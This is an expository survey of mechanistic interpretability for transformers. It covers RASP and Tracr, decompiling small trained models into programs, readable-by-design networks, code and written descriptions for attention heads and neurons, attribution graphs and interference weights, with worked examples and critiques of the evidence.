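Only `aggregate` moves information between positions. RASP also has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

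These limits make even counting awkward. An average doesn't reveal how many values went into it, so a head can't directly report how often a token occurs. The program below solves this with a start marker, §, at position 0, which it adds to every selection:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
count = 1 / share - 1
```

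For the word "hello", it computes:

| Token | § | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions selected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| `share` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `count` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At each "l", the selection contains the start marker and both copies of "l". The average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, which the last line converts to 2.

The RASP program for counting tokens needs one layer with one head. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer of that size on the same task, without showing it the program. It reached 100% accuracy, and its attention pattern closely resembled the program's. Their sorting program needs two layers, but transformers with only one layer learned to sort with about 99% accuracy. The one-layer transformers seem to have counted how often each token occurred and worked out the order from the totals, which is possible when there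 are few different tokens. A RASP program therefore shows one way a transformer could do a task, which may not be the way a trained transformer does it.

### From a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that supplies them. Tracr works in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph that shows which variables depend on which.
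2. It lists the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

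For example, Miller and colleagues studied ablation using a model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP records in one of the other two whether the current token is an x. An attention head then averages that value over the tokens so far and writes the result to the remaining one.

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because the program is known in advance. However, they have no superposition and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream with a single trained matrix and left all the other weights unchanged. The letter-counting model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

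A compiled sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, even though the training penalised differences between them. The compressed model stored the target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, since real models are much less orderly.

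### From weights to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with small transformers that have the same design as GPT-2 and were trained in the ordinary way. They rewrite each one as a program and then simplify the program.

The rewriting uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, the token's embedding plus the position's embedding. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ consist of zeros and a single 1 that identifies the token or the position. If $M$ combines a head's query and key matrices, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

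$$t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_j$$

Each part becomes a `select` operation in a new version of RASP called D-RASP. The matrix $E^\top M E$ has a row and a column for every token, and each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. A person can read this matrix, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no individual meaning.

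The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become new variables. Each MLP becomes a per-position operation. Repeating this for every layer produces a program with exactly the same outputs as the model, provided that layer normalisation doesn't interfere.

Layer normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so its effect on a sum is not the sum of its effects on the parts. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed scaling can replace it with negligible change to the model's behaviour:

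$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

The rewriting is exact only if the two sides are equal. In practice, the method fits the constants $\gamma'$ and then checks how well the altered model agrees with the original.

#### Pruning sixteen million lines

The exact program is far too long to read. For one of the models, which finds the most frequent token in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. This model has four layers with four heads each. In every layer, each existing variable produces four more, one per head, and separate MLP outputs then double the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 2,000 after three layers. Each head in the fourth layer compares every pair of these variables, so the four heads together need $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, `select` operations.

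The method prunes in stages to avoid writing out all these lines. It first removes connections between whole components, then paths through several components, and finally individual comparisons between queries and keys. Each connection has a gate, and a closed gate passes on a learned constant instead of information about the input. Training adjusts the gates to keep as few connections as possible while preserving the model's output probabilities.

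The program for the most-frequent-token model shrank to three lines. It averages the token vectors over the input, uses the resulting shares as logits, and applies softmax. The full translation of a one-layer model for the same task had 56 lines and shrank to a program equivalent to this one.

#### Named operations

The last stage tries to replace the remaining matrices with named operations, or primitives. For example, `k == q` means "attend where the values match", and `k == q-1` means "attend to the previous position". A primitive for MLPs sets the largest value in a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. The method accepts a replacement only if the program still agrees closely enough with the model.

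In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers. The method simplifies these tables where possible by setting entries to zero or rounding them to whole numbers. The number of lines understates a program's length because one line can contain a table with an entry for every pair of tokens.

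### Copying a string without repeats

One model learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Its program uses only primitives. In simplified form, it is:

```
prev   = aggregate(select(k=pos,  q=pos,   k == q-1), token)
next   = aggregate(select(k=prev, q=token, k == q),   token)
logits = next + a constant preference for the end marker
```

The first line records the previous token at every position:

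| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
| `prev` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

If the model has just written 14, the second line finds position 2, where `prev` is 14, and retrieves the token there, 23. It then retrieves 6 after 23, and 9 after 6. A special case for the separator retrieves the first number. When no numbers are left to copy, the constant preference makes the model write the end marker.

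Redwood Research tested this same simple account of induction on web text with causal scrubbing, and it did poorly. It works much better here, probably because this model learned only to copy.

The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, both 23 and 6 have 14 as their previous token, so the second line would return a mixture of the two. For strings that may repeat a token but not a pair of neighbouring tokens, Huang and colleagues found programs that use more context. None of their models learned to copy long strings with unrestricted repeats.

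Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep, and uses the start marker much as the counting program does. One head averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening and closing brackets but not their numbers. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single token. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share.

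### Which models the method could decompile

*Thinking Like Transformers* left open whether trained models usually contain short programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If the models that handle longer inputs do so by running such a program, decompilation should work on them and fail on the rest.

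Huang and colleagues tested this on models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The tasks included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as all strings of balanced brackets. For these, the model had to identify every symbol that could come next.

| Type of task | Tasks where a model generalised | Decompiled among these | Decompiled among the rest |
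|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

For five of the formal languages, a model generalised but decompilation failed because a fixed scaling could not replace layer normalisation. Some of the nine successes are less impressive than others. One language consists of strings of 1s, so the same symbols are always allowed next and the program doesn't need to look at the input. For another, the program needs only the current symbol.

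#### What 90% agreement means

Huang and colleagues counted decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs. The final programs averaged 95% agreement. This measure is strict in that a single different prediction makes the whole input count as a disagreement. However, a successful program can differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and a random sample may miss rare cases where they differ more.

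Matching outputs are also weak evidence that a program and a model share a mechanism, since a textbook sorting program would match any good sorting model. Huang and colleagues have better evidence because they obtained their programs by translating particular weights and then removing connections while the behaviour stayed nearly the same.

The method could fit a wrong program, because it learns constants and can refit the MLPs. Its failures on the other models are reassuring, since a method that could fit anything would have succeeded on them too. But models that can't handle long inputs may behave erratically on them, which makes any short program hard to fit. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on inputs of up to 50 tokens, with six models that were nearly perfect at that length but poor at longer ones. They decompiled three. The method found no short program in the other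 three, although they gave correct answers on almost all of these inputs.

#### Ten models per task

The link between generalisation and decompilation was looser when Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
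| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeats | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeats | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three models that did not generalise could be decompiled, and at least three that did generalise could not. Generalisation is therefore a good but imperfect sign that a model contains a short program. The last column also shows that models trained on the same task can have different programs, although Huang and colleagues found the programs similar in most cases.

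### Networks designed to be read as code

Researchers can restrict a transformer's architecture so that every possible set of weights corresponds to readable code, instead of decompiling an ordinary transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) with networks they call Transformer Programs.

In these networks, every variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each component adds a new variable without changing the existing ones. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head attends only to the nearest position whose key matches. Each MLP reads two variables and works as a look-up table. A head that attends to a single position can't count, so special heads do this instead.

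Ordinary training makes small adjustments, so it can't directly make all-or-nothing choices such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues instead train a probability for each option. During training, the network uses random mixtures of the options that gradually approach single choices. At the end, they keep only the most probable option for each choice and automatically convert the network into Python.

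The Python program computes the same function as the final network, so there is no translation error to measure. A programmer can run it in an ordinary debugger and check it for mistakes. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines what accuracy scores can hide in such programs.

#### What exact code costs

Transformer Programs were less accurate than ordinary transformers on most tasks, especially harder ones. With inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, they reached over 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, 98.4% on a more complicated counting task, and 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. The gap between them and ordinary transformers grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

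Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training. For many of these tasks, a person can write a perfect program within the same restrictions, but training doesn't find it.

The programs can also be hard to understand because of their length, even though the code is exact. One for sorting up to eight tokens has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that produce the final answer. One of its heads raises the score of 1 at the early output positions if the input contains a 1, and raises the score of 4 at most later positions if the input contains a 4. Many such rules together sort short strings well, but they don't resemble the short procedure a programmer would write.

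The method also worked for identifying names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The best Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, while an ordinary small transformer scored 70.5. One of the program's rules makes the label "location" more likely after words such as "at" or "in". For tasks like this, Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the program as a collection of separate rules instead of a single algorithm.

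#### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to obtain formulas. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. Attention heads can only copy a number from another position, and small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually reading two numbers each. As in Transformer Programs, the model's choices become closer to all-or-nothing during training.

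To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They describe each MLP using symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas that fit data. They then combine these pieces, working backwards from the output.

For example, one network had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1, and 0 otherwise. With $x_t$ as the current bit and $x_{t-1}$ as the previous one, the extracted code computes

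$$v = 3.57\,(x_t - 0.41)(x_{t-1} - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$$

This looks arbitrary, but multiplying it out gives

$$y \approx 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01$$

Apart from small errors, this is $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they reached 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on `div_3` and 2% on `magnetic`. They also closely fitted five tasks with continuous values. But Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. The formulas also only approximate the trained network, unlike a Transformer Program's code.

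The Discrete Transformer is less able to combine information than an ordinary transformer. Each head copies only one number, so if the answer depends on many positions, the network may need more layers as inputs get longer. The counting program for "hello" has no direct equivalent in the Discrete Transformer, because it uses one head to average over several positions.

The restrictions also affect which algorithm the network learns. When the task was to output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used an MLP to compute $x_{t-1} + \max(0, x_t - x_{t-1})$. Without MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. Both programs are correct, so extracting one from a restricted network doesn't show how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

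### Language models

Huang and colleagues tested only small models, each trained on a single task, and left language models to future work. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training data is so varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. They point to induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models and which work like the program for copying without repeats.

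Size is one obstacle to translating larger models. The full translation of GPT-2 small would have more than $10^{32}$ lines, by the same count that gave 16 million for the four-layer model. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but nobody has shown that it would leave a short program. The tables would also be much larger, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A table of how strongly each token attends to every other would have 2.5 billion entries. The method also assumes that the model adds a position embedding to each token. GPT-2 does this, but most current language models represent position differently.

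In such a program, the first step of the sentiment algorithm would probably be a table with a value for every token, and a person would have to recognise what the values mean. A more limited approach replaces individual attention heads with code and leaves most of the language model as it is.

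## Replacing parts of language models with code and written descriptions

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python code that predicts where each attention head takes information from. They did not change the rest of the head, which determines what information it copies.

### Python programs for attention heads

They studied BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, which have 1,664 attention heads between them. The procedure has five steps:

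1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention proportions.
2. Give Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest 2.5% of these proportions, and ask for a Python function that predicts the head's whole attention pattern from the text alone.
3. Score the function, show Claude where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Pool the programs written for all the heads in a model, and give each head the program that fits it best.
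5. Run the model with the program's pattern in place of the head's own.

The programs for all four models cost about $150 to produce. The score is the overlap between the head's real pattern $A$ and the program's pattern $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head at the second "movie" gives 60% of its attention to the adjective, 30% to the verb and 10% to the first token, while the program gives 50% each to the adjective and the verb. The smaller of the two values for each token add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 and the larger to 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The program puts 80% of the attention in the right place, but the score is lower because the larger values include the misplaced 20% twice, once where the program gives too little attention and once where it gives too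 much.

With the best program for each head, the mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, which means that roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention was in the right place. The paper's appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The programs fitted BERT much less well, perhaps because its heads can also attend to later tokens.

A program can have a high overlap with a head's attention without capturing what the head does. Many heads send most of their attention to the first token, often when they have nothing useful to copy. If a head always gives the first token 90% of its attention, a one-line program that attends only to that token scores 82%, even though the remaining 10% may be the only part that affects the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues found that programs of this kind fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and they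 acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple.

The best program for a head was also rarely the one Claude had written for it. Another head's program fitted better for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. According to the appendix, a head's own program had a mean overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Claude therefore seldom worked out an individual head's behaviour from the examples, and much of the final score comes from searching a large collection of candidates. The chosen programs may still be right, since several heads may follow the same rule. But the best of several hundred candidates will look somewhat better than it is unless it is scored on text that wasn't used to choose it.

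### Code compared with deletion

To test whether the programs preserve the model's behaviour, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs in order of overlap, starting with the best fits. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, equivalent to a rise from 10 tokens to 11.6. The test used the same kind of stories as those used to produce the programs, and the replaced heads were the quarter that were easiest to imitate.

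As one control, the team gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This shows that the model is sensitive to wrong patterns, but a wrong pattern brings in unwanted information, which may do more harm than having no head at all. Deleting the heads in the same order is the fairer comparison:

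| Model | Perplexity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Code better at every level tested | No clear difference until about half the heads |
| TinyLlama | No clear difference below about a quarter of heads | No clear difference until about a third |
| Llama-3B | Code better at every level tested | Code better |

On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models kept their accuracy with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The comparison with deletion supports a weaker conclusion, because if a model answers just as well without a head, its accuracy can't show whether the replacement is right. The benchmark scores are also imprecise, since each comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points near 50%. The better evidence comes from GPT-2 and Llama-3B,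 where perplexity was lower with the code than with the heads deleted.

Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would explain only part of the head. For head 7.1 in the sentiment circuit, the program might implement the rule "from a repeated noun, attend to earlier adjectives and verbs". Readers could then see where the head attends, but the model's weights would still determine that it copies sentiment rather than, say, tense. The program can also match the attention pattern without describing how the model computes it. For example, Claude could write code that finds adjectives with spaCy, a software library that labels parts of speech, whereas the head has to find them from the residual stream.

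### Written descriptions of neurons

Code suits attention because an attention pattern is a table of positions. For MLP neurons, researchers more often write a description in ordinary language and test how well it predicts when the neuron is active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

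To find the activations that matter, the team first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, so a description that covers only these cases could account for much of what a neuron does.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped a neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This goes further than a label because it also describes the neuron's connections.

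AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Other tests measured how useful the descriptions were:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a passage activates the neuron | Random text | 95% correct |
| Estimate strong activations token by token and put the estimates into the model | Neuron ablated | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
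| Write text that activates the neuron | Strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Higher activation |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to American states could distinguish passages about Colorado from most random passages, but not from passages about Utah. A given neuron is also inactive on most text. If only 1 passage in 100 activated it, and the judge was wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of passage, about five in six of the passages the judge picked would not have activated the neuron.

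The repair test is harder to pass by accident because later layers have to be able to use the estimates. Its scale runs from 0% for the ablated neuron to 100% for the most that any estimate could repair. Writing text that activates the neuron shows that the description identifies something the neuron responds to, but it would not reveal whether the description leaves something else out. For example, text about Colorado could produce a record activation even if nobody had noticed that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

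The study's analysis of what neurons compute also includes random directions as a baseline. Such baselines matter because Heap and colleagues found that automatically generated descriptions of features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

#### How many neurons a prediction needs

Leaving out 92% of the activations sounds like a large simplification, but the remainder may still be too large to read. A group that publishes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

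| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. For Goodfire's own model, the share rises from 7.8% to 18% after counting an expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left intact. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers it to 12%.

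inneratom-ai also questions why neurons inside experts look so specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into groups with K-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness there comes from the sorting of tokens before they reach the neurons. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, which sorts its tokens differently.

These numbers concern everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, but a single task can need far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when each neuron was measured before the MLP's last matrix mixes it with the others.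 So a neuron-by-neuron description may be short enough for a circuit even when it is too long for the whole model. But the test sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so whatever they have in common remains unexplained.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Before this return to neurons, many researchers had concluded that it was better to learn new units. Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding features first, then working out how they interact. To find the features, researchers can train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, whose units are easier to label than the original neurons.

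For a single prompt, researchers can simplify this model further by fixing the attention proportions and the scaling in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The steps between features are then mostly addition and multiplication by constants, so each feature's contribution to later features and to the answer is easy to calculate. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

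The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP exactly, so the graph needs an error term. If $m$ is the MLP's real output, $f_k$ the activation of feature $k$, and $d_k$ the vector that this feature writes, then

$$m = \sum_k f_k\, d_k + e$$

where $e$ is whatever the features leave out. Suppose an MLP adds 3.0 to the logit difference between "great" and "terrible", and the features account for 2.2 of it. The graph can trace the 2.2 back through earlier features to words such as "incredible". The other 0.8 enters as an error term with nothing before it. If the model combined the adjective and the verb in that part of the MLP, the graph would show an algorithm without that step.

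Researchers calculate the error from the real output, so adding it back makes the simplified model match the original on that prompt, however poor the features are. A perfect match is therefore not evidence for the labels. More informative checks are how much of the answer passes through error terms and whether changing a feature in the original model has the effect the graph predicts. Arora and colleagues avoid these errors by using the model's own neurons. They use fixed values only to estimate which neurons matter, then test the resulting circuit in the original model. For a question that requires getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

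Holding the attention proportions fixed also leaves out part of the algorithm. A graph for the film prompt could show that sentiment travels from "incredible" to "movie" through head 7.1, but not why the head attends to "incredible", so the rule for finding the emotional words would be missing.

A graph also describes only one prompt. To turn it into an algorithm, researchers have to show that its features play the same roles across a whole domain. In principle, they could determine this from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

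### Training models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse models, which have far fewer nonzero weights to read, by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training update. For a particular task, they then removed every part the model could do without. This left circuits such as one with nine connections that closes a quotation mark.

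This circuit is more complete than the Python programs or the neuron descriptions. It specifies, in terms of the model's own weights, where the head attends, what it copies and which neurons produced that information. But the model has to be trained to be sparse from the start, and sparser models are less capable for their size. Making sparse models larger improves the tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but they remain very expensive to train and run.

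Circuits in weight-sparse models can also be small and readable yet unfaithful to the model's computation, as Drori found in a replication cited in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The search favors circuits that do the task with few parts, and those parts may do it differently from the full model. The quotation-mark circuit therefore needs to be tested with the same interventions on intermediate values as any other proposed algorithm.

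### Interference weights in an ordinary model

Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic asked how much of an ordinary model's computation they could read from its connections. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other feature and on every possible next token. These effects are called virtual weights because the model does not store them separately. Each is a product of matrices connected through the residual stream.

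The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so most pairs of directions overlap a little. This overlap produces virtual weights even between unrelated things. Virtual weights that don't affect the model's behaviour, or that make its predictions worse, are called interference weights.

For example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection exists only because the model had to fit many tokens into few dimensions, but a researcher reading the weights might invent another reason for it.

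To separate such weights from useful ones, the team measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%, its effectiveness on that prompt is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. If the token's probability is 0.1%, the effectiveness is only about 0.0005. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but ineffective because other parts of the model make "utions" very improbable.

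Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place among the continuations of "IN", after "T". Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. The size of a weight was a much poorer guide to whether it was helpful.

Large weights can also be misleading even when they do affect the model. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. It relies on attention to recognise code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from responding to them. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which could suggest that it counts positions, but position information also reaches it through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel.

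#### The number of weights that remain

The team then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The original model's loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 331 million | – |
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

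Most of the virtual weights can therefore be removed, but the remaining 15% are still about 17 times as many as the original model's weights. A better way of finding interference wouldn't solve this, because 47.6% of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average. The team estimates that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require at least 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%.

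Turner and colleagues suspect they described the model in the wrong terms. Describing a rule such as "tokens that end a word lead to tokens that begin one" would take thousands of connections between individual tokens, but only one between two categories of token. If the model works with such categories, a much shorter description could exist, but nobody has found one yet, even for a model with one layer.

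Interference is also an obstacle in larger models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), Anthropic researchers call it a central problem in moving from studying single prompts to studying the whole model, and say they turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation in the one-layer model and is impractical in a frontier model.

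### Whether networks are already legible

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the outlook is much better. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made a neuron that responds to both cats and cars a standard example of a unit with unrelated meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading, and that superposition doesn't explain the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. On this view, the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

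The essay's main evidence from image models is an experiment with InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

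For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the new percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

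That last choice greatly affects the result. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalisation. It explains how the three came to share a neuron, and they are clearly related. But someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself", so an algorithmic description would have to list both. Testing predictions on new text, as Goodfire does, is a better measure of a description's completeness than judging whether the examples seem related.

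*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Some researchers praised the essay extravagantly, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

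Cammarata's estimate of 90% counts neurons whose activity a person can label, while Hilton's estimate of 0.01% refers to the model's inner workings as a whole. Interference illustrates this difference, because in the one-layer model it appears even between tokens, whose meaning nobody disputes. Clear labels for neurons would therefore help researchers choose an algorithm's variables, but researchers would still have to find out which connections carry out its steps.

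### Full reverse engineering and nearer-term work

The argument for trying to understand whole models goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. testingthewaters (2026) returns to it in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, while replying to Goodfire. Language models can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and their developers often discover this only after training. If researchers could read a model's computation like source code, they might explain such behaviour, find problems that tests have missed, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

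In small examples, understanding a model's circuit can help predict where the model will fail. Gao and colleagues predicted that a model would fail on long lists because its circuit took an average, and it did. Descriptions based on typical text are less suited to predicting failures, since the situations that matter most for safety may be rare or absent in that text.

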